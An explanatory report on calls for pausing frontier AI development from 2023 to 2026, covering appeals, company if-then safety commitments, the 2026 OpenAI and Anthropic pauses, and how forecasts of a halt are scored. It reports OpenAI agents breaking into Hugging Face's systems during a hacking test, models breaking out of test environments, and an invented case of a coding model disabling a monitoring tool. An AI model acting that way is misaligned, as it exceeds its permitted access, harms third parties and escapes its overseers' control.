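# Predictions that AI development would be halted or paused, and how they have fared

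## What counts as a halt, and how a forecast of one is scored

A halt to AI development is a deliberate stop, temporary or lasting, to the training or release of AI models. Most proposals for a halt concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop for six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The laboratories did not stop. Since then, some people have continued to ask for a halt, others have put odds on one, and others have argued that one is impossible. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its own training for two weeks. Whether that counts as the kind of halt people had asked for or bet on depends on the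 definition.

### Calls, forecasts and impossibility claims

Calls for a pause, forecasts of one and claims that one is impossible need separate treatment, because a person can want a pause, think it unlikely and still believe it possible. "Laboratories should pause" is a call, "They will pause before 2028, with probability 10%" is a forecast, and "Nobody can make them pause" is an impossibility claim. A call may have been good advice even if nobody followed it. A forecast is scored by how well its probability fits what happened by its date. A single counterexample disproves an impossibility claim, but years without a halt do little to prove it, because people often don't do things they could do.

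Many of the people behind the 2023 letter expected no pause, so it should not be counted as a failed prediction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 people, most of them among the letter's first signatories, and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with nearly every line. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, said that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted his view on record, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort, said much the same in an interview in Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, explaining that his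 aim had been to make the conversation respectable.

This evidence is limited because all of these people described their expectations after the letter had come out, when the laboratories were visibly carrying on, and because the survey was student coursework with a small, self-selected sample. So the letter's failure is little evidence that its signatories were bad forecasters, but they get no credit for foresight either, since a forecast counts only if somebody wrote it down beforehand.

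Claims that a pause was impossible came just as early. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposed pause "not plausibly implementable", in a remark that Mollman also quotes. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons (authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, safe development is possible) mostly support "undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, so he presumably means that a halt is infeasible for the whole field, not for a single company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China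 that the United States is serious about a deal. This is a call for a pause and should not be scored as a forecast.

### What there is to stop

Developers make a frontier model in stages, and a halt can apply to any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

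In pretraining, developers spend weeks or months running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Pretraining is a natural target for a halt because it needs so much hardware. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. But if only pretraining stopped, developers could still improve their existing base models. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. A threshold on the size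 of a single pretraining run therefore limits capability gains less than it would have in 2023.

The later training includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well, such as writing code that passes a check. In much of this work, models now run programs, use tools and sometimes reach networks, which is why a company might stop RL first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk workloads for this reason. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

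Testing overlaps with RL, since developers usually alternate between the two until a model meets their specifications. A halt that covered training but exempted testing would not have covered the activity that led to OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

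The last stage is release, to paying customers or to the public. A company that holds a model back at this stage can still use it internally, where outsiders see little, and can still train its successor. Once a company has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, so a stop at this stage has to come before the weights are published. Models already on the market stay there unless somebody withdraws them, and developers keep updating them with small amounts of further training.

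Some of what drives AI progress would continue even if frontier training stopped completely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a pause in which companies must spend all their computing power on serving existing models to customers. Their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run those models, and the companies might stockpile training data to use when the pause ends. Chips would also keep improving. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes the worry, known as compute overhang, that developers would apply all the hardware progress made during a pause at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump in capability instead of a gradual rise.

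### Six kinds of halt

Alexander was summarising a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. He sorted their proposals largely by how the pause would be designed. A simple pause is a request that companies stop for about six months. A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader's head start allows. A regulatory pause lasts until a supervising agency is ready, and a total stop has no planned end. These categories are useful for arguing about which pause would be wise, but they work less well for scoring forecasts, because an observer often cannot tell whether a stop came just before AI became dangerous. This report therefore uses its own classification, below, which sorts halts by who stops, what they stop, and on whose authority, all of which are easier to check. All the examples are invented.

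| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | A developer holds back a finished or nearly finished model while training elsewhere goes on | A company finishes a model in March, finds that it gives usable advice on growing pathogens, and keeps it from customers until July |
| Partial company pause | One company stops some of its training for safety reasons | After a coding model disables a monitoring tool, its developer shuts down RL on coding tasks for ten days and carries on pretraining the next model |
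| Full company pause | One company stops all its training above a stated size for safety reasons | A company suspends every run larger than the one that produced its current flagship until outside auditors have checked its security |
| Coordinated pause | Two or more rival developers stop comparable training over the same period because they agreed to | Three rivals sign an agreement and suspend pretraining from May to August |
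| Government-ordered halt | A state forbids training or release within its jurisdiction | A parliament bans the largest training runs for a year, and companies abroad continue theirs |
| International halt | States agree to stop or cap training and to check each other's compliance | Two governments cap the size of training runs and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres |

If two rivals each suspend training in the same month for their own reasons, those are two company pauses, because a coordinated pause requires an agreement. A run that a company abandons because it ran out of money is not a safety pause. A state that bans one chatbot from its market has ordered a halt under the definition above, even if no training run has stopped, so a count of government-ordered halts means little unless it separates halts to release from halts to training. A moratorium is a halt that someone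 announces as a rule for everyone in a field, for a set time or until a condition is met. A government-ordered or international halt can take that form, but a company's own pause cannot.

An episode can also fit two of the table's categories. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, including some for its upcoming model Astra, and delayed parts of that model's development and release. This was both a partial company pause and a release delay. The Indian Express's shorter description, that OpenAI had paused training on Astra, is easy to mistake for a larger pause.

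Pacing does not count as a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. One of its proposals would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. Such a rule would slow progress a great deal, but frontier training would continue.

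Pacing can amount to a halt at the extreme. If the customers' share were raised to 100%, no compute would be left for frontier training, and the AI Futures Project lists a mandated temporary pause among its options for pacing. Forecasters still have good reason to distinguish the two. Observers can date a halt because training or a release that was under way or due has stopped. To establish that pacing has occurred, they must estimate how fast capability would have grown otherwise, and honest people may disagree widely about that. A slowdown should therefore not count as a halt when forecasts are scored, whether the forecaster predicted a halt or predicted that none would come.

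### Resolution criteria and the Brier score

The definition of a halt matters more once someone puts a probability on one. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish resolution criteria with each question, which are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. For a question about a pause, good criteria specify the companies, the kind and size of training, the minimum length of the stop, the reason for it, the deadline and the evidence that will settle a dispute.

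Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% chance to the statement "OpenAI will pause training for safety reasons before September". Whether the August pause made the statement true depends on the question's criteria. The question would resolve No if they required a stop to all large training runs for at least thirty days, but Yes if a one-week stop to RL on any model meant for release was enough.

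The choice of evidence can matter almost as much. In mid-September The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI's largest planned run reportedly remained on hold, but OpenAI had already said that on 28 August it restarted a large frontier run it had paused earlier. A question about the length of that stop could resolve differently depending on which account its author chose, and the more authoritative account here is a company's report on itself.

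The usual measure of how well a forecast did is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a qualifying pause a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if none comes and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. Someone who considers a pause impossible and forecasts 0% scores 0, the best possible score, as long as no qualifying pause comes, and 1, the worst possible, if one does.

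Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

All this holds on average, but not necessarily for a single outcome. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which they give 10% happens. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while a rival says 1%. Nine times in ten there is no pause, and the rival gets the better score, 0.0001 against 0.01. The order reverses only over many such questions, where the rival averages about 0.098 and the forecaster who had the chance right averages 0.090. Likewise, a pause that does happen doesn't show that the 10% forecast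 was wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

Telling the two apart takes many questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events, there is a 12% chance that none of them occurs. Questions about AI halts are also related to each other, because a single serious accident could lead to a company pause, a government order and talks between states within the same few months. Twenty such questions may therefore provide little more information than two or three.

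## Public appeals for a halt, from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 letter has come to represent the whole idea of pausing AI, although its request was fairly narrow. Later campaigns differed from it in both what they wanted stopped and whom they asked to stop it.

### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute wanted laboratories to coordinate a pause, and governments to order a halt if they would not.

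The pause would last "at least 6 months". During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit, that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody in 2023 knew how to meet that standard for a large language model. The institute stated no condition for ending the pause and did not explain whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished.

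The proposed pause would cover only the training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The institute said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and it wanted researchers to keep making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. A laboratory could have complied with the letter while selling its current models and training smaller ones. But the threshold was hard to apply because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computation went into training it. Even a rival that accepted the institute's proxy, total training computation, could not work out whether its next training run would exceed the threshold.

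The pause also had to be "public and verifiable", but the letter contains no method for checking it. The closest it comes is the tracking of "large pools of computational capability", one of the governance measures that developers and policymakers were to speed up at the same time. Inspectors would have needed roughly that kind of tracking already in place to verify a pause.

In its letter, the institute said "all key actors" had to take part in the pause, but it did not list them. It quoted OpenAI's remark that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now." If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the institute wrote, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter set no date for a moratorium and addressed no particular government. No government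 suspended frontier training in the following six months.

### Who signed and who did not

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the letter's first day in the news. They included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder also reported the signatures of Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The total later passed 30,000.

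Some early signatures were false. The Future of Life Institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people had then added other people's names to the list "incorrectly and maliciously". It tightened its checks on signatures and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

Who didn't sign mattered more than how many people did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, and they ran the laboratories best placed to train a model stronger than GPT-4. Among the signatories' companies, Stability AI was known for generating images, and Conjecture had nothing near GPT-4's level, so most signatories were asking other people to stop. Signatories also remained free to compete. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Its first model, released that November,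 was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI did not breach the letter's terms, but Musk was plainly preparing to compete.

### What the laboratories did next

In April 2023 Altman said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. OpenAI's schedule happened to match part of the request, but the company had not paused in any useful sense, since it had not stopped any work or made a promise that outsiders could check.

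Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and said in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. If Google had joined a pause from March to September, it would probably have had to interrupt work on Gemini. The common claim that the letter would have stopped nothing is therefore doubtful for Google's next flagship model, though it is fair for OpenAI's.

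By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had counted over 30 models trained with at least about as much computation as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The industry had moved far in the direction that the signatories feared, but the models Epoch AI counted do not amount to 30 breaches of the letter. A six-month pause would have ended long before most of them existed, and equal computation does not guarantee equal or greater ability.

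The organisers acknowledged that the pause had not happened. On the first anniversary Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, wrote that companies had instead made "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". Tegmark had been more positive in September 2023. He told the Guardian that executives had privately said they would like to pause, but that none could do it alone while the others raced on. He also said the letter had had more effect than he expected, citing US Senate hearings and the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host.

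It is hard to know how much of that credit the letter deserves. ChatGPT had reached a mass audience only months earlier and GPT-4 had just come out, so politicians had reasons to hold hearings even without the letter. The letter probably did make it easier to discuss catastrophic risk in public.

### Objections to a short pause

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who shared the signatories' fears. In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Many participants had signed the letter, but by Alexander's account the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, because people had signed the letter as a compromise between the positions they actually held.

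One complaint was that six months was too short to constrain developers. They commonly spend longer than that preparing for their next large training run, so they could promise to pause, keep preparing and lose nothing. A defender can answer that even a short pause would have been a rehearsal, because laboratories would have had to agree on a threshold, let somebody in to check it and discover what went wrong. That benefit is real but limited, since a pause in which companies lose nothing reveals little about whether they would stop if they had a lot to lose.

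A longer pause would answer the complaint that six months is too short, but it would add to the worry about compute overhang, a jump in capability when the pause ends, unless it also restricted the accumulation of chips. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer could buy only about 19% more computation for the same money after six months, but 5.7 times as much after five years. Developers could also keep buying chips during the pause, which would make the jump larger. Several of the longer proposals in the debate assumed that governments would monitor and control advanced chips, which would reduce the problem but require a far more intrusive agreement.

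Another objection was that a voluntary pause would let more careless developers catch up, since those most willing to honour it are presumably those most worried about safety. Supporters of what Alexander called a surgical pause want the careful leader to keep its lead and pause only when extra time for safety work is most valuable. The letter's conditions, that every key actor take part and that others be able to verify the pause, partly address this problem. A pause that met them would stop rivals from catching up, but the letter didn't explain how to meet them. A surgical pause would also be difficult, because the leader would have to recognise the dangerous moment before it passed and be willing to stop when its models were most valuable.

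Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, also argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable models, so freezing capabilities would slow the safety work a pause was meant to help. Three years later, some observers think more capable models have made a pause more useful. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a man who used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six more months "might decide how this goes". If he is right, a short pause would help much more in 2026 than it would have in 2023. But the agents also speed up work on making models more capable, so the gain depends on the pause covering that work too.

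Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, and her colleagues objected that the letter focused on science-fiction scenarios and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop because he thought making such systems safe might take decades.

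### How the demands changed

Later organisers had to choose between asking for more, as Yudkowsky did, and asking for something that the laboratories' own staff would sign.

| Date and appeal | Demand | Signatories | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 | Immediate | No pause |
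| May 2023, statement on extinction risk | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority; no halt | Hundreds of researchers and executives | None | No specific action to carry out |
| Since spring 2023, PauseAI | A treaty to pause the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control | None: a campaign group | None | No treaty |
| September 2025, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | An enforceable international agreement on what AI must never do or be used for | About 200 people at launch, later over 300, and more than 90 organisations | End of 2026 | Not met; states still discussing a framework |
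| October 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence* | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Over 50,000 early on, later over 134,000 | None | No prohibition |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for an international effort to build the means of slowing AI | 1,134 laboratory employees at launch, over 1,200 within days | None | OpenAI proposed one possible measure of progress |
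| September 2026, state lawmakers' appeal | Laboratories to agree on pacing among themselves | Lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws | Immediate | Separate proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to reduce. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, about two months after declining to sign the pause letter. They were evidently willing to say in public that their products might end in catastrophe, but not to endorse a request to stop. The statement does not call for a halt, so later events cannot count as its failure, and citing it as a call for a pause is a misreading.

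Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023. The group also calls for a pause, but on terms that are harder to satisfy than the institute's. The institute had asked for a voluntary stop lasting a set number of months, while PauseAI wants an international treaty and a stop that lasts until a condition is met. Its members lobby politicians and protest outside AI companies, though no laboratory has stopped training in response to a demonstration. In May 2024 they demonstrated in several countries on the same day. Street protests continue. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* advertised a demonstration at the company.

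In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a new appeal, this time against superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories soon after publication and described the supporters as a bipartisan coalition. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama. The count on the institute's website has since passed 134,000, more than four times the 2023 letter's.

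The two documents are hard to compare by signatures alone. In 2023 the institute wanted specific companies to interrupt work they might be doing that week. The ban it wanted in 2025 was on something no company had yet built, with no start date and no threshold for when research becomes development of superintelligence. A company could agree with the 2025 document and keep training larger models, as long as it maintained that none of them was superintelligence. People who want a lasting ban will reasonably regard the new demand as stronger, but it is also much less likely to fail visibly.

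### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the appeal came from inside the laboratories. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy from the following day lists 1,171, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

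The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capability might then grow faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need "the option to buy time". They add that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They therefore ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

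The statement asks for a means of slowing AI development but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". That wording allowed people who disagree about what should happen next to sign it. In the comments that Mowshowitz collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while opposing any stop. The 2023 letter also brought together people with different aims, but few of them wanted what it demanded in that form, whereas everyone who signed in 2026 could sincerely want what the statement requested.

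It is less certain how widely the laboratories' staff share this view. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch, which found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of the employees Trask found on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). These percentages understate support by an unknown amount, because many of those employees do not work on frontier models and not signing does not imply opposition. Signatures were more common among senior scientists. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, a reversal from 2023, when Musk was the best-known supporter of a pause and the heads of rival laboratories did not join the call.

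Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", arguing that readers may take it to mean today's problem of models that break out of test environments, while signatories privately mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz accepts that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The statement is strong evidence that senior people in the industry want the ability to slow down, but only weak evidence of how many would use it.

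Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, the lead lawmakers behind what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately by mutual agreement, without waiting for the federal government. The New York State Assembly (2026) posted their appeal.

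The statement's request has so far led to more proposals than working tools. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling number indicates progress in pretraining. OpenAI asked other developers to publish their figures and suggested using the measure to pace development. An agreement to limit the speed of development does need a way to measure it, but this one would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Amodei has set out his own case for pacing in two essays.

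### The red lines deadline

The red lines call is the easiest of the appeals since 2023 to score, because its organisers named a date. They launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with about 200 signatories, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Pachocki signed this one too, as did Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

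The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers do not endorse any of these in particular and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they insist that governments reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and that it be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call could succeed completely without halting any training run.

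With less than a month left, the campaign is very unlikely to succeed. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, have run for more than a decade. In Geneva on 21 November, states agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they made no commitment to binding rules, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

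Two days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He formally asked member states only "to begin discussions" on it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the same summit President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, which implies that it does not yet.

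On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and on ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those would be preliminary steps towards the kind of red lines the campaign wants. Even if states met his one-year target, their framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

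## Companies that promised to stop, and the pauses of 2026

Within months of the 2023 letter, AI developers began writing rules for when to stop their own work. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies made if-then commitments, published promises to stop or add safeguards if a model reaches a stated danger level. These were easier to accept than the letter's request because they did not require anyone to stop immediately.

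### How an if-then commitment works

The developer first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety rules of American laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. A model at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than an internet search would provide. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model is Critical in hacking if, roughly, it can attack well-defended real systems without human help. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

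The developer then tests its models as they improve. Testing only before release would be too late, because staff may already be using the model and a thief could steal it. In 2023 Anthropic therefore promised to test during training as well, each time the effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. Testers also try to set the warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level of capability, so that a model does not pass that level between tests.

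Once a model reaches the level, the developer must have safeguards that prevent misuse by customers, for instance by blocking answers about pathogens, and safeguards that protect the model's weights from theft. A developer that can protect the weights but cannot yet block misuse may withhold the model from customers and continue training. A developer that cannot protect the weights must both withhold the model and stop training, because the weights could be stolen even if customers have no access.

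OpenAI drew a similar line in the 2025 version of its framework. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well. OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. Google DeepMind gave itself more flexibility in the first version of its framework. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take extra steps such as more precise testing.

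In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required it to weaken or hold back any ASL-3 model that lacked the required safeguards. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Because the tests came out in the company's favour, the episode gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would have held back a dangerous model for months.

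Before any of these policies existed, companies had already held back finished models for months. According to MTS, an AI news programme, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious use, and delayed GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says his company held back the first Claude for about six months. These were release delays from a time when fewer companies were competing.

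### Where the mechanism gives way

The company that would lose money if its model reached the danger level makes the decision at every step. It sets that level and describes it in words such as "significantly", which leave room for judgement. Test results often don't settle whether a model has reached it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, though it had not confirmed this. In August 2026 OpenAI said much the same about Astra and the Critical level for hacking. Both companies were cautious, but a less careful one could have treated equally ambiguous results as permission to continue.

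Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories already test their models and that third-party testing should be standard by now, but that neither forces anyone to act on the results. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its overview of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic wrote the framework to satisfy a California law, and Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". If he is right, regulators may end up enforcing a different document from the one that guides the company's decisions.

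Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR, what it calls "employee-like access". Mowshowitz praises the commitment but says the laboratories have not fully honoured it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

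The company can also change the rule. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that overall risk would not rise much. MTS reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI had some evidence that Astra might be Critical, it was planning to revise the framework again. Revising a framework doesn't always weaken it, since companies may learn things from real models that they didn't know when they wrote the rules. But if a company can amend its promise just when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have only the company's reputation to rely on.

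### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic accepted in its 2023 policy that it would have to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, says of the old pledge in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that if the company believed its tools' capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

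Her summary leaves out an exception to the pledge. In the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception nearly the general rule. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

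Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that a voluntary pause lets careless developers get ahead and that those who stop can no longer do safety research on leading models, both familiar objections from the 2023 debate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not really help anyone. The company added that many test results had proved ambiguous, that a single company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

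Competition is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, because a developer that stopped for two years would probably lose its influence over the field and its revenue. It is a much weaker argument against pausing for a few weeks to fix a known fault. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or leave a wider safety margin, but they do not obviously justify a weaker promise about what happens when a model fails.

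Chris Painter, a policy director at METR, told TIME he was worried that danger could grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. The condition about a significant lead is another difficulty. In November Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is not a significant lead, the duty to pause will almost never apply. If it is, Anthropic again has to decide who has one.

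The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The headline described what had happened to the promises better than it predicted what came next. Within about six months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily paused some of their training.

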